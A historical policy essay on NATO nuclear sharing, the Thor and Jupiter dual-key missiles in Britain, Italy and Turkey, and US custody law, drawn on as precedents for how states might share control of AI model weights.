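# NATO nuclear sharing, dual-key missiles and permissive action links as precedents for shared control of AI models

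## Who holds a weapon and who may use it

From the late 1950s the United States stationed nuclear weapons on the territory of its allies in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the military alliance it had formed with Canada and ten European states in 1949. Allied crews manned many of the missiles, guns and aircraft that would have carried those weapons, but American personnel guarded the warheads and the American president made the final decision on their use. Part of this system survives as nuclear sharing, under which allied air forces train to deliver American bombs that remain in American custody until release. Some allies accepted these terms and some disputed them, while Britain and France built their own nuclear forces. Their experience is relevant to whether several states could jointly control an advanced AI model that one country or company has made and the others have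 come to need.

Shared control of nuclear weapons and of AI models involves a supplier and a host. The supplier is the state or company that makes the item and keeps some control over it after placing it abroad. The host is the state on whose territory the item sits or whose forces or agencies would use it. Control of a weapon includes at least five powers (possession, veto, assured access, withdrawal and a say in the plans), and one government can hold some of them while the other holds the rest.

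### Five powers under one word

Possession means physically holding and guarding a weapon, which American officials called custody. In 1948 a committee linking the armed forces with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission defined custody as accounting for weapons, protecting them in storage, inspecting and repairing them, and making them available for training and scientific study. The definition, which appears in the US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), does not give the custodian the right to fire a weapon.

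A unit can operate a weapon without having custody of it. In January 1969, the states' National Guards still manned over half of the active air-defence units in the continental United States. Guardsmen were not employees of the Department of Defense, so they could not have custody of their nuclear warheads, and a separate federal detachment at each site controlled access to the plug that armed the warheads. The parts of a weapon can also be held separately. In 1950 the United States moved bomb assemblies to Britain without their nuclear components, which the Atomic Energy Commission kept in the United States for aircraft to bring over in an emergency.

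A veto is the power to stop a use. Assured access is the power to use the item even when the supplier refuses. Suppose a missile stands in an allied country and launches only if two officers, one from each government, each turn a key. This is a dual key, and the Thor missiles that Britain hosted from the late 1950s worked on that principle. Compare it with a missile that either officer could launch alone:

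| Supplier's officer | Host's officer | Launch needs both keys | Launch needs either key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| turns key | turns key | launch | launch |
| turns key | refuses | no launch | launch |
| refuses | turns key | no launch | launch |
| refuses | refuses | no launch | no launch |

The dual key gives the host only a veto. The host can block a launch that the supplier wants, but it cannot launch without the supplier's consent. No lock, however clever, could give the host assured access and preserve the supplier's veto, because assured access means the host can launch even when the supplier refuses.

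If a lock opens to any *k* of *n* keys, each held by a different party, any *k* holders acting together can use the weapon, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block its use. With two of two, both holders must agree to fire, so either can block. With two of three, no holder can fire or block alone. If a supplier and two hosts each held one of the three keys, the hosts could fire over the supplier's objection, so a supplier would presumably hesitate to offer such a lock.

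The host can veto only the launch of a missile to which it has a key. The supplier can still fire others from its own soil or from a submarine, and the host may suffer the retaliation anyway. The supplier's veto lasts only as long as the lock resists tampering, and a host with possession of the missile, tools and enough time might bypass the supplier's key.

Withdrawal is the supplier's power to take the item back, or to stop replacing or maintaining it. President Kennedy used something close to it in May 1961. According to the US Department of Defense, he approved his predecessor's plan to move more weapons out to the military, on condition that no additional ones went to support non-American forces until he had seen new studies of NATO strategy. The allies could then count on fewer weapons than the plan had foreseen, even though none of them had asked to fire one and been refused.

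Finally, an ally may have a say in planning which targets to strike, at what point in a war, and on what conditions. This gives the ally influence in advance but no control over firing the weapon. The supplier may also have its own reasons for wanting allies involved. In a policy paper published in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954*, American officials argued for telling selected allies more about atomic weapons, partly so that those allies could plan their own defence intelligently. They also hoped it would inspire the allies to act with the United States in a crisis, which would leave Washington freer to use the weapons. However, members of Congress who toured the European sites in late 1960 found that allied operating crews received little or no classified atomic data, even where Washington had already given it to their governments.

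### Always and never

A state that designs controls for its nuclear weapons faces a conflict even if no ally is involved. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) describes it using the political scientist Peter Feaver's term, the always/never dilemma: the weapons should always launch when ordered and never without proper authorisation. Leaders who worry most about a surprise attack can delegate the ability to fire to lower commanders in advance. This saves time but makes an unwanted launch more likely, because fewer people have to agree. If leaders worry more about a rogue or mistaken launch, they can add layers of approval, but this slows the response, and an enemy may destroy the arsenal before it can be used.

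Another political scientist, Scott Sagan, thought politicians had demanded the impossible of the American commands. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he describes forces that had to be ready every day of the year to strike a huge range of Soviet targets at a moment's notice.

Soldiers fire nuclear weapons, so every state must give them the ability to do so at some point. According to Arceneaux, states differ in whether they do this in peacetime, early in a crisis or late in one. He considers late delegation the least dangerous for crisis stability. States that delegate late often store warheads apart from their missiles and fit technical locks, and they accept that an enemy's first strike might leave them unable to retaliate.

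Sharing a weapon makes this harder because the host and the supplier may disagree about whose order counts as authorisation, and better engineering cannot settle that disagreement. If the host's government orders a launch without the supplier's agreement and the missile does not fire, the host will judge that the weapon failed the "always" test, while the supplier will judge that it passed the "never" test.

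Around 1960, as reaction times in Europe shortened, the United States kept less of a physical barrier between its allies and the warheads. For slower weapons such as the Honest John, a short-range rocket, the American custodian kept an essential part (the nuclear capsule or the arming plug) away from the warhead until an authenticated order arrived. Other forces could not wait that long. NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general who also commanded the United States forces there, authorised each allied squadron he thought capable to keep two aircraft on fifteen minutes' notice. For the Thor and the Jupiter, both intermediate-range missiles, the Pentagon judged that removing a vital part would delay the launch too much, so custody depended on an intergovernmental agreement and an American officer's control of the launch. Permissive action links, coded locks inside the weapon itself,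 were a later attempt to restore a physical barrier without slowing the launch.

### Why an ally might doubt the promise

Extended deterrence is a nuclear power's promise to use its weapons in defence of an ally. To keep that promise, an American president would have to risk American cities to defend an ally's. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that wants the United States to give up unnecessary commitments of this kind, argues that the promise becomes less believable when the ally's fate is not vital to the state defending it. Accepting this argument does not require accepting the policy. Denis Healey, a British defence secretary of the 1960s, is often credited with saying that American retaliation needed only five per cent credibility to deter the Soviets but ninety-five per cent to reassure the allies. The figures are rhetorical, but the asymmetry makes sense, because even a small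 chance of annihilation may be enough to stop an attacker, while an ally may be frightened by even a small chance of being abandoned.

Allies are again doubting the American nuclear promise. In 2025, the German chancellor Friedrich Merz and the Polish prime minister Donald Tusk were among those who asked what would follow if the United States proved unreliable (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The European Nuclear Study Group's *Mind the Deterrence Gap* (2026) describes Europe's reliance on the American deterrent as at its most politically fragile since the Cold War. American officials reply that the nuclear promise still stands. RUSI's *NATO 3.0*, an analysis from a London defence institute, notes that they repeatedly separate this promise from the conventional forces they want Europe to replace. The analysis also notes that Washington had not ruled out taking Greenland, the territory of a NATO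 ally, by force. Official reassurance is some evidence of present intentions, but it cannot settle the allies' worry about what a president would do with American cities at stake.

Stationing warheads in Europe only partly answered the doubt. It tied American personnel and weapons to the defence of a particular place and gave allied crews a role. It did not help an ally that specifically feared an American refusal, because that ally needed assured access, which American law did not allow.

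### What American law forbade and allowed

The first Atomic Energy Act, of 1946, put atomic energy under the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The act, as compiled in Udell's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments* (1976), barred the Commission from distributing fissionable material to any foreign government, prohibited unauthorised transfers of atomic weapons and gave no permission for their export. It also barred exchanges of information with other nations on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who disclosed weapons data to give a foreign nation an advantage could be imprisoned for up to twenty years. The president could direct the Commission to deliver weapons to the American armed forces, but in July 1948 President Truman declined to transfer the stockpile to them.

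The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 loosened the rules on sharing nuclear information. The Pentagon could now give allies the data they needed to plan their defence, train their people and assess an enemy's nuclear forces. This data could include a weapon's size, weight and effects, so long as it did not reveal important information about the design of the weapon's nuclear components.

The amendments of July 1958, which followed the first Soviet satellites, went further and set the limits for later nuclear sharing. The president could transfer the non-nuclear parts of a weapons *system*, such as a missile without its warhead, provided this did not contribute significantly to the recipient's ability to design or make atomic weapons. A country that had already made "substantial progress" in developing them could also receive non-nuclear parts of the weapons themselves, nuclear material for use in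 them and design information. Each agreement had to go before Congress for sixty days (thirty during the Congress then sitting), and the two Houses could block it by a joint vote.

Section 92 of the US Atomic Energy Act prohibited any person from possessing or transferring an atomic weapon except as section 91 provided, and section 91 allowed the president to have complete weapons delivered only to the US Department of Defense. Even Britain, which had its own bomb, could not buy a complete American one. Hansard's *United Kingdom and USA Atomic Energy* records the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, telling the House of Commons on 15 July 1958 that the amended Act still did not permit the transfer of complete weapons or of their manufactured nuclear components. An ally could therefore own a missile, but its warhead had to remain in American custody.

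The Act referred to possession, transfer and control but did not use the word "custody". The US Department of Defense traces the term's first use in this context to December 1957, when Secretary of State John Foster Dulles offered NATO a stockpile of warheads "under U.S. custody". NATO's military headquarters took custody to mean that nobody could get at a weapon without authorisation except by an act of force, but it did not specify how much force.

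Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought the law was being loosened. Chet Holifield, its acting chairman in the February 1960 hearings, could accept an American weapon on an allied interceptor while the aircraft was on the ground, but held that American possession ended when it took off. Senator Clinton Anderson went further, regarding any American warhead attached to an allied aircraft or missile as already in joint custody. He proposed that Congress amend the law to permit joint possession openly, and to allow transfers to allies once war or a declared national emergency had begun.

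The Pentagon conceded that two keys meant joint control of the missile system, but maintained that the American custodian's overriding control of the launch amounted to full possession of the warhead. This seems the weaker side of the argument, because the power to veto a launch does not prove possession. An American officer could prevent a launch by refusing to turn his key, but his refusal would not stop a determined host from seizing the warhead. The dispute changed little for the host, because the executive's reading of the Act gave it no more power to fire over an American refusal than Congress's did.

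### The same questions about AI models

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists largely of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, which its developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power and scarce expertise, but the result is a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model, copy it or train it further. Some developers publish their weights and cannot effectively recall them afterwards. Others keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over a network, so customers send requests and receive answers without holding the model.

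A government that builds its administration or defences around a foreign model of this second kind depends on the supplier for every use. The company can refuse a request, change the model or close the account, and its own government may order it to do so. Moving the weights to a data centre in the host country would change who possesses them, but if they stay encrypted and the supplier keeps a required key, the host still cannot run the model without the supplier's consent. Some proposals for joint control of weights would require more than one party's consent to unlock or run a model. They have the same problem as the two-key missile. A host that fears misuse may be content with a veto, but one that fears losing the model needs assured access, which a consent requirement does not provide.

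For a warhead or a model alike, the five powers come down to these questions:

- Who physically holds it, and what would it take for someone else to seize it?
- Whose refusal stops a use, and would that refusal hold against the party in possession?
- Can the host use it when the supplier says no?
- Can the supplier take it back, or let it lapse by ending supply and upkeep?
- What say does the host have in the plans for its use, and does that say bind anyone when the time comes?

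## Thor missiles in Britain, 1957–1963

Thor was an American liquid-fuelled missile with a range of about 1,500 miles, too short to reach the Soviet Union from the United States. The US Air Force therefore needed allied territory for it, and in July 1956 American officials asked informally about putting such missiles in Britain. The Suez crisis interrupted the talks that autumn. According to Twigge and Scott, in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, Thor then became a useful way to repair relations between the two governments. But the Air Ministry in London doubted the missile's worth and feared that accepting it would endanger Blue Streak, a missile Britain was developing itself.

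President Eisenhower and Harold Macmillan met in Bermuda in March 1957 and agreed in principle that the United States would provide missiles for British forces to operate. Macmillan described the terms to Parliament on 1 April, in a statement that Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom* reproduces. The rockets would belong to the British government and only British personnel could fire them. But American law kept the warheads under American control, and "to that extent the Americans will have negative control", meaning a supplier's veto. Macmillan added that the decision to launch would rest with both governments for as long as Britain relied on American warheads, "and only so long". Britain had tested its own atomic bomb in 1952, so he could present the American veto as temporary.

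The launch of the first Soviet satellite in October 1957 made Washington impatient to deploy the missiles. Sir Harold Caccia, the British ambassador to the United States, thought London might turn this impatience "to our special advantage". The Americans had planned to man some of the missile squadrons themselves, but dropped the plan that same month because of political opposition in Britain.

### The joint-decision clause

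The Labour opposition was already asking what ministers knew about American nuclear operations from British soil and what they could do to stop them. Clement Attlee's government and President Truman had reached an understanding that the use of American bombers based in Britain would be a joint decision in an emergency. This was a promise, and no British officer held a key to the bombers. Late in 1957 the British government asked for a paragraph in the missile agreement "which would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over missiles that might later go to American bases in Britain. The word "appear" suggests that ministers wanted a provision they could show to Parliament as much as one that would work in a war.

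By late January 1958 the negotiators had a draft under which each government would hold a key. Orders would run through the US Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's long-range bombers, rather than through NATO's supreme commander in Europe. But American officials told the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, that they would not deploy the missiles unless the text referred to Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

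Both sides' drafts required a joint decision to use the missiles, but they differed over what should guide it. In the American draft, the two governments would decide as they thought appropriate "in the light of the undertaking" in Article 5, which the draft spelled out. On 16 February, in *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, Macmillan proposed that the governments instead decide "in the light of the circumstances at the time", while "having regard to" their treaty undertaking.

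A critic could have read the American version as advance British consent to a launch whenever any ally was attacked. Hansard (1958) records that the Labour MP Konni Zilliacus had asked about such consent only four days earlier, and that the defence minister, Duncan Sandys, had replied that no such agreement existed. Macmillan's wording made that reading harder to defend. The American secretaries of state and defence preferred their own draft but advised Eisenhower to accept the British one because it kept the reference to Article 5. The final agreement of 22 February, published as the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), used Macmillan's language, which protected Britain's freedom to refuse a launch but gave it no new freedom to order one.

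Macmillan also had two other provisions removed. One would have kept the agreement in force indefinitely, and the other would have let American crews man the first squadron if the Royal Air Force (RAF) had not finished training its own. Eisenhower replied that he would do his best to keep any mention of interim American crews out of American statements (U.S. Department of State, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, 1958). Two days later Sandys told the House of Commons that the American government had not asked to man missiles in Britain, which is hard to reconcile with the provision Macmillan had just had removed.

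In the same statement, Sandys promised that nobody would launch the missiles without "a joint positive decision of both Governments", and stressed that this meant governments, not military commanders (Hansard, 1958). The United States would pay for the missiles, and Britain would spend about £10 million, mainly on the sites. George Brown, for Labour, observed that Britain would have much less control over Thor than over its V-bombers, the jets that carried its own nuclear weapons. He asked whether Britain would make its own warhead for the missile to gain complete control. Sandys said it would not, because Britain was concentrating on a more advanced rocket of its own. Another Labour member, Frank Beswick, complained that Britain was supplying labour and money for purposes that only the United States could decide, which overstated the case because Britain could always refuse to approve a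 launch.

Beswick also asked Macmillan how two governments could reach a decision before the missiles or bombers had to go. According to Hansard, Macmillan answered, "That is another problem." Officials took up the question in the spring of 1958. A British *Aide Memoire* warned that ministers might have as little as forty minutes to decide on retaliation, and that they would need different arrangements once Soviet missiles replaced bombers as the main threat. In June, Robert Murphy of the State Department and Sir Patrick Dean of the Foreign Office agreed on how the president and prime minister would consult. Their procedure covered American nuclear forces based in Britain and British forces with American warheads. *A matter of joint decision*, a history of the procedure's origins, describes how later leaders kept renewing it.

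### How a launch would have worked

The RAF received 60 Thors, each with a 1.44-megaton warhead, roughly a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. It stationed three at each of four main bases and sixteen disused wartime airfields, mostly in eastern England. The first squadrons became operational in 1959, and deployment was complete by April 1960.

A launch required two orders, one from the prime minister and one from the US president. The British order would go through Bomber Command, the RAF's nuclear bomber headquarters, to the British launch officer at the site. The American order would go through Strategic Air Command and its 7th Air Division in Britain to an American authentication officer at the same site. Each officer had to receive a valid coded message from his own side.

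The countdown took about fifteen minutes. One former RAF launch control officer described five phases to Twigge and Scott:

1. The crew checked the equipment and target data and began the countdown.
2. The shelter rolled back, the missile rose to the vertical, and the crew entered the target data.
3. The crew loaded the fuel and rechecked the data and the valves.
4. The missile switched to its internal power supply, and the crew topped up the liquid oxygen if necessary.
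5. The officers received authenticated launch codes and turned their keys, and the engine started.

The British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead, so the American decision mattered only at the end. An RAF crew could presumably have carried out most of the countdown before that decision was made.

Crews could also pause the countdown eight minutes from launch, with the missile upright but not yet fuelled, or two minutes from launch, with it fuelled. At the second pause, liquid oxygen froze some of the components after about two hours, and the crew then had to unload the fuel and give the missile six hours to recover. To avoid having the whole force out of action at once, the RAF could hold only fifteen missiles at two minutes' notice at a time.

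Unlike a bomber, a missile also could not be recalled after launch. In 1959 the vice-chief of the air staff told the head of Bomber Command that committing the Thors and deciding not to recall the bombers were "one and the same decision". Governments could keep consulting while bombers flew towards their targets, but they had to finish before the keys were turned to launch a Thor.

### Where to keep the warheads

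Planners at first assumed that the Americans would store the warheads centrally and bring them out only in a crisis. This would have made custody simple, because British crews would have had missiles without warheads in peacetime. But the missiles would have taken 57 hours to become operational if the warheads were stored at Lakenheath, an air base in Suffolk, and 24 hours if they were stored at the main missile bases. With the warheads permanently fitted, the missiles needed 15 minutes.

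The American senator Stuart Symington heard these figures on a visit and threatened to complain to Congress. The Air Ministry also wanted the warheads fitted to the missiles. British ministers hesitated, partly because lightning might strike an armed missile and cause an explosion, though officials considered the risk negligible. The Joint Intelligence Committee then reported that Britain could expect only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. Warheads from Lakenheath would have arrived more than a day late, and even those at the main bases would have left no time to spare. A ministerial paper of January 1960 concluded that Thor without its warheads fitted would be "largely valueless".

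Fitting the warheads to the missiles made the legal question of custody more acute. On 16 May 1960 the American secretary of state, Christian Herter, received a letter whose writer argued that a warhead fixed to a missile under another nation's operational control could hardly be in exclusive American custody when "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys". Twigge and Scott name the writer only as Anderson. He was probably Senator Clinton Anderson, who took the same view of warheads on allied aircraft. The U.S. Department of State's *List of Persons* identifies the senator as chairman of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

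The letter also pointed out that Britain held a key. If one key amounted to exclusive custody, Britain could claim exclusive custody of the same warhead, and the two claims could not both be true. The Pentagon had made this objection harder to answer by assuring Congress earlier that it would keep custody of nuclear weapons separate from their delivery vehicles. The decision to fit the warheads still came that month. In July a Bomber Command directive required the force to be able to react at all times within the short warning it would have of an attack already on its way.

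Both governments pushed for this change. Britain wanted the missile to be of some use in a surprise attack and had not asked for more power over the weapon, but the change removed the physical barrier between British crews and American warheads.

### How strong was each veto?

In 1958 Sandys assured the Commons that the warheads would stay unarmed and that nobody could launch a Thor by accident. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed one, although only the American key was supposed to arm the warhead. American personnel and the missile's manufacturer, Douglas, corrected the fault throughout the force, and both governments played down the incident. The United States later told Britain about a wider problem, by then over, in which a particular combination of accidents could have launched many American missiles at once.

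A crew might also have tried to bypass the second key deliberately. Another former launch officer recalled that thinking up ways to do so was "a game we all played", apparently to find weaknesses that could be fixed. Twigge and Scott found no suggestion that any RAF crew seriously considered doing it. They conclude that it was "perhaps not impossible" for a British crew to have armed a missile in a crisis without American consent, because the Thors never received the coded locks that the United States later fitted to other weapons. They thought it virtually inconceivable that an American could have done so without British consent, because only one American took part in each launch and the rest of the crew was British.

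This evidence is thin, because it rests largely on what officers remembered decades later and nobody tested whether British crews could defeat the American safeguard. It does suggest that Britain's veto was stronger than America's in practice, though the two were equal on paper, because British personnel surrounded the missiles. But this did not give Britain assured access to the weapons. A British government could not plan its defence around the hope that its crews might defeat the safeguard on the day, and it could hardly have threatened Moscow with a launch it had promised Washington never to make alone.

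Britain also depended on the United States for much besides the key. In May 1959 British and American air force officers agreed that the RAF could not yet launch the missiles without American personnel and contractors. All spare parts came from the United States, with urgent items reaching a site within fifty hours. If the Americans had stopped deliveries, the missiles would eventually have stopped working, regardless of who held the keys.

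### The missiles in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis, the only time the Thor force came close to war, showed that Britain could put the missiles on a war footing by itself. On the morning of 27 October, Macmillan told the chief of the air staff that he wanted Bomber Command ready to act but not openly alerted. Two hours later, Bomber Command went to a higher state of alert. Its commander, Sir Kenneth Cross, had 59 of the 60 Thors brought to fifteen minutes' readiness by telephone alone. Cross apparently did not consult the Americans. The American officers at the sites would have known, but Scott Sagan found no sign in the records that senior people in Washington did.

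In Washington, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the British ambassador that it would be very serious if the Soviets moved their missiles in Cuba into a firing position or fitted them with nuclear warheads. By then, the Thors in England had carried warheads for about two years.

Macmillan saw a diplomatic use for the Thors. On 26 October he asked Kennedy by telephone whether immobilising Britain's Thors during negotiations would help the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, save face. Kennedy promised to "put that into the machinery", but he worried that too many such offers would draw attention to the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy. The next day Macmillan drafted a formal proposal to Khrushchev, and Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, replied that the president thought it "not yet right". Caccia, now the most senior official at the Foreign Office, feared that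 if Britain asked for delay at the last minute, Kennedy would conclude that it had wanted "to chicken out". The British ambassador to the United Nations had instructions to raise the Thors with the acting secretary-general, but did not mention them in their conversation. The crisis ended without a deal on the Thors, after Kennedy had secretly promised to remove the Jupiters.

Macmillan could have immobilised the missiles without Kennedy's help, since British crews manned them and every launch needed the British key. He asked Kennedy first because he did not want to interfere with American diplomacy, and he dropped the idea after a cool response. The key did not give him much influence over American decisions about Cuba either. Kennedy had promised to telephone before doing anything drastic, but Caccia warned that this "does not mean that we shall be consulted". The British chiefs of staff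 also expected to be informed more than consulted before any American attack on Cuba.

### Why Britain gave up the borrowed weapons

By October 1962 the Thors were already being phased out. Labour had objected to them from the start, and its main military argument was that Thor suited only a first strike. The missiles stood above ground at fixed sites and took 15 minutes to launch, so a Soviet attack would probably destroy any not yet launched. Such a weapon gives its owner a reason to fire early and the enemy a reason to attack it first. A petition from Aberdeen, recorded in Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1958), had called the bases an incitement to attack. In May 1962 the Labour MP Roy Mason told the Commons that Thor was antiquated, highly vulnerable and aggressive, and had cost £12 million to maintain over the past year (Hansard, 1962). Hansard's *Thor Missiles* gives a much lower official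 figure of £4–5 million a year, including personnel.

The British government had cancelled Blue Streak in 1960 and planned to buy Skybolt, an American missile carried by bombers. The RAF now praised Thor for much the same features that had counted against Blue Streak as a first-strike weapon, which made the government's reasoning awkward. Either government could end the Thor agreement after five years, and in May 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told London that American support for the missiles would stop in October 1964. If Britain had kept them any longer, it would have had to pay for their upkeep.

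Peter Thorneycroft, who became defence minister that July, told his colleagues that the deployment should end because Thor was not part of Britain's independent contribution to the deterrent, could never be a satisfactory second-strike weapon, and required a lot of manpower and money. He announced the decision on 1 August, and Patrick Gordon Walker welcomed it for Labour, which had long urged it, as Hansard (1962) records. Cross argued after the Cuban crisis that the missiles had proved themselves and should stay until at least April 1964. Thorneycroft disagreed, and the last Thors came off operational duty in August 1963. The government expected the closure to free 3,000 to 4,000 men, according to Hansard's *Skybolt and Thor Missiles*.

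Only the first of Thorneycroft's reasons concerned control, and the other two might have been enough to end Thor even if Britain had owned the warheads. The American bombs lent to the RAF under a parallel arrangement, Project E, are a better test of how much control mattered, because the RAF thought well of the bombs themselves. Britain had begun building V-bombers faster than the bombs to arm them, and had only fourteen atomic bombs in 1956. The United States agreed to store American bombs at RAF bases, under American guard, for British aircraft to carry if the president released them. The RAF meant to equip half of its planned force of 144 V-bombers this way.

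American custody of the bombs caused daily problems. British staff could not enter the American storage areas, so bases had to store British and American bombs separately. Handing over the bombs added ten minutes to the bombers' reaction time. The RAF also wanted to disperse its aircraft to remote airfields in a crisis, so that a single attack could not catch them all on the ground. But the American guards had to stay with the bombs at all times, and neither could move to those airfields. The custody rule was meant to prevent unauthorised use, but it also made the bombers more vulnerable to attack.

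The more serious objection was political. Sandys and the chief of the air staff, Sir Dermot Boyle, argued that Britain must be able to start a nuclear war by itself, and that it could not use its whole force that way if half the bombers needed American permission. When the United States offered larger bombs in 1958, the Treasury asked whether Britain could now stop making its own. The RAF's director of plans worried that if Britain kept the borrowed bombs, Washington would go on underestimating Britain's independent strength and would give British views less weight.

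In July 1960 the Air Council, which ran the RAF, decided to phase the American bombs out of the strategic force by the end of 1962, as British ones became available. But RAF aircraft assigned to NATO carried American bombs into the 1970s, and the British Army in Germany relied on American warheads until the early 1990s. Britain seems to have tolerated the American veto over weapons meant for a common NATO battle, but not over the force meant to protect Britain if the Americans stayed out.

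## Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, 1959–1963

Italy and Turkey had no nuclear weapons of their own when the United States offered them Jupiter, a liquid-fuelled missile of the same generation as Thor, whereas Britain could give up borrowed weapons because it was building its own. NATO's heads of government had agreed in December 1957 to bring such missiles to Europe, but Seydi (2010) recounts in *Turkish–American Relations and the Cuban Missile Crisis, 1957–63* that only Britain, Italy and Turkey took them. Other members feared provoking Moscow or their own voters. Turkey was not Washington's first choice. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, and some American diplomats expected a strong Soviet reaction to missiles so close to the Soviet border, but few other countries offered to host them after France refused.

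### Who could fire a Jupiter

Italy received 30 missiles in two squadrons and Turkey 15 in one, with three missiles at each launch position. Technicians from Chrysler, the manufacturer, finished the last Italian position in June 1961. They then moved to Çiğli, an airfield near Izmir, Turkey, where all five positions were operational by March 1962. The United States supplied the missiles, trained Italian and Turkish airmen to operate and maintain them, and kept custody of the warheads. Seydi calls the arrangements for ownership and custody confusing.

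Thor had two national chains of command, but the Jupiters came under Norstad's NATO command in peace and war. He could launch those in Turkey only with the consent of the American and Turkish governments. The NATO command did not weaken the American veto, since Norstad was also the American commander in Europe. In September 1962 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the White House a briefing which stressed that nobody could use an American nuclear weapon in any kind of war until the president had authorised it (Lemnitzer, 1962, *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas*).

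It is less clear whether Turkey could have enforced its own veto. Criss (1997), in *Strategic nuclear missiles in Turkey*, writes that Turkish personnel would not have operated the missiles on a double-key basis. This need not contradict Seydi, because a government can have a right to consent to a launch without having an officer on site who can physically block it. American airmen manned the Turkish sites at first. They handed over the first of the five launch positions on 19 October 1962, three days before President Kennedy announced that Soviet missiles were in Cuba. If that was the only handover by then, Turkish crews were in charge of three of the fifteen missiles when the crisis became public.

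Norstad had seen an advantage in such delays. In February 1959 he told Secretary of State Dulles that if people were worried about the Turks misusing the missiles, "we could drag out indefinitely arrangements" that kept American personnel at the sites. Italy was probably better placed than Turkey to block a launch, because by October 1960 enough Italian airmen had finished training in the United States to man both squadrons.

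### Italy's written veto

Italian leaders wanted standing in the alliance. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, heard in Rome that the missiles had put Italy "one-up" on the other members without nuclear weapons. Italian leaders also had to answer the Communists and Socialists, who campaigned against the bases. The government assured these critics that the installations would be under exclusive national control and that nobody could use the missiles without Italian consent. The claim of exclusive control ignored the American custodians, but the missile agreement did require Italy's "agreement" to a launch.

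In 1961 Italy tried to get the same power over the other American nuclear weapons on its soil. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents, summarises the demand as one for "control in the use" of any such weapon. The two governments were then negotiating a stockpile agreement to cover the weapons' storage. In July the State Department (1961) told its embassy in Rome to resist adding a consent clause, because no other stockpile agreement contained one and other allies might demand the same. Officials also feared that allies with a right to consent would ask for physical controls to enforce it, which could slow NATO's response in an emergency. They understood that a promise of consent was weaker than a key, but wanted neither in the agreement.

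The American ambassador, G. Frederick Reinhardt, urged Washington to give way. In a September telegram (State Department, 1961), he pointed out that Italy had let weapons in under informal arrangements. It had tolerated nuclear weapons at the Aviano air base without even informal approval, and had never asked how many there were. Now it wanted to be consulted on numbers, and American refusals had made it suspect that Washington meant to store more weapons in Italy than Italian defence required. Reinhardt warned that Italy could still limit the numbers by restricting storage space, because even the American draft required its agreement on storage sites.

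Reinhardt and Norstad both thought the United States could not legitimately deny Italy a consent clause, but Norstad preferred to replace the word "agreement" with "consultation", which would have given Italy a right to be heard instead of a veto. When Reinhardt wrote, Italy had a written veto over the Jupiters but was still asking for one over the other weapons.

Italy does not seem to have sought assured access. *Procedure for the decision to use nuclear weapons*, a May 1961 paper from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, proposed that NATO should decide by majority on any use other than a response to an attack, and that the majority had to include the United States. Under that rule, the other allies could have outvoted Italy but not the United States.

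### Turkey's proof of commitment

Turkey's prime minister, Adnan Menderes, and his foreign minister, Fatin Rüştü Zorlu, feared the Soviet Union and needed American money. Criss puts Turkey's balance-of-payments deficit at about $350 million in 1958, when the country received $359 million in foreign aid, including $234 million from the United States. She suggests that Turkish leaders saw the missiles as a way to make the dependence mutual, because the United States could hardly abandon a country where it kept warheads and had invested about $100 million in each missile squadron.

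In September 1959 the Turkish government accepted the American draft within a week, without changes. The two governments kept the notes secret, and Turkish newspapers wrote about "rockets" and rarely used the word "nuclear". Under the notes, Turkey received the missiles and training for its crews, and a launch required its consent. Turkish officials repeatedly described the Jupiters as "firm proof" of the American commitment to their security. They did not think submarines cruising the Mediterranean could provide such proof.

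Some Turkish officers disagreed. Sezai Orkunt, then in the defence attaché's office in Washington, told Criss that he and his colleagues had sent home numerous reports on the strategic and political liabilities of the missile project, which was code-named Ibrahim II. When he later became the general staff's director of intelligence, he could not find any of them in the files.

Washington had doubts too. In February 1961 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy advised against building the Turkish sites, because a surprise attack would probably destroy the missiles before anyone could fire them. It preferred Polaris, a missile carried by submarines with American crews. That spring, at Kennedy's request, Secretary of State Dean Rusk raised cancellation with Selim Sarper, who had become Turkey's foreign minister after the army overthrew Menderes in 1960. Sarper objected that the Turkish parliament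 had just approved its share of the costs. He also thought it would be demoralising to lose the Jupiters before Polaris reached the Mediterranean, which would not happen until spring 1963.

Kennedy's advisers then recommended going ahead, mainly because cancelling might look weak after Nikita Khrushchev's hard line at the Vienna summit in June. They also cited Sarper's reaction and Norstad's support for the missiles. Turkey's objection therefore had some influence in 1961, when Washington had its own reasons for keeping the missiles.

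### Kennedy's orders before the Cuban crisis

By 1962 the White House worried that someone in Europe might fire an American weapon without authority. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed five programmes for fitting weapons with coded locks, later called permissive action links. According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*, a reprint of National Security Archive material, one of the five covered only the Jupiter warheads and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. In June Kennedy chose a broader programme for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, including those of American forces. In September, weeks before the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon was still considering the installation schedule.

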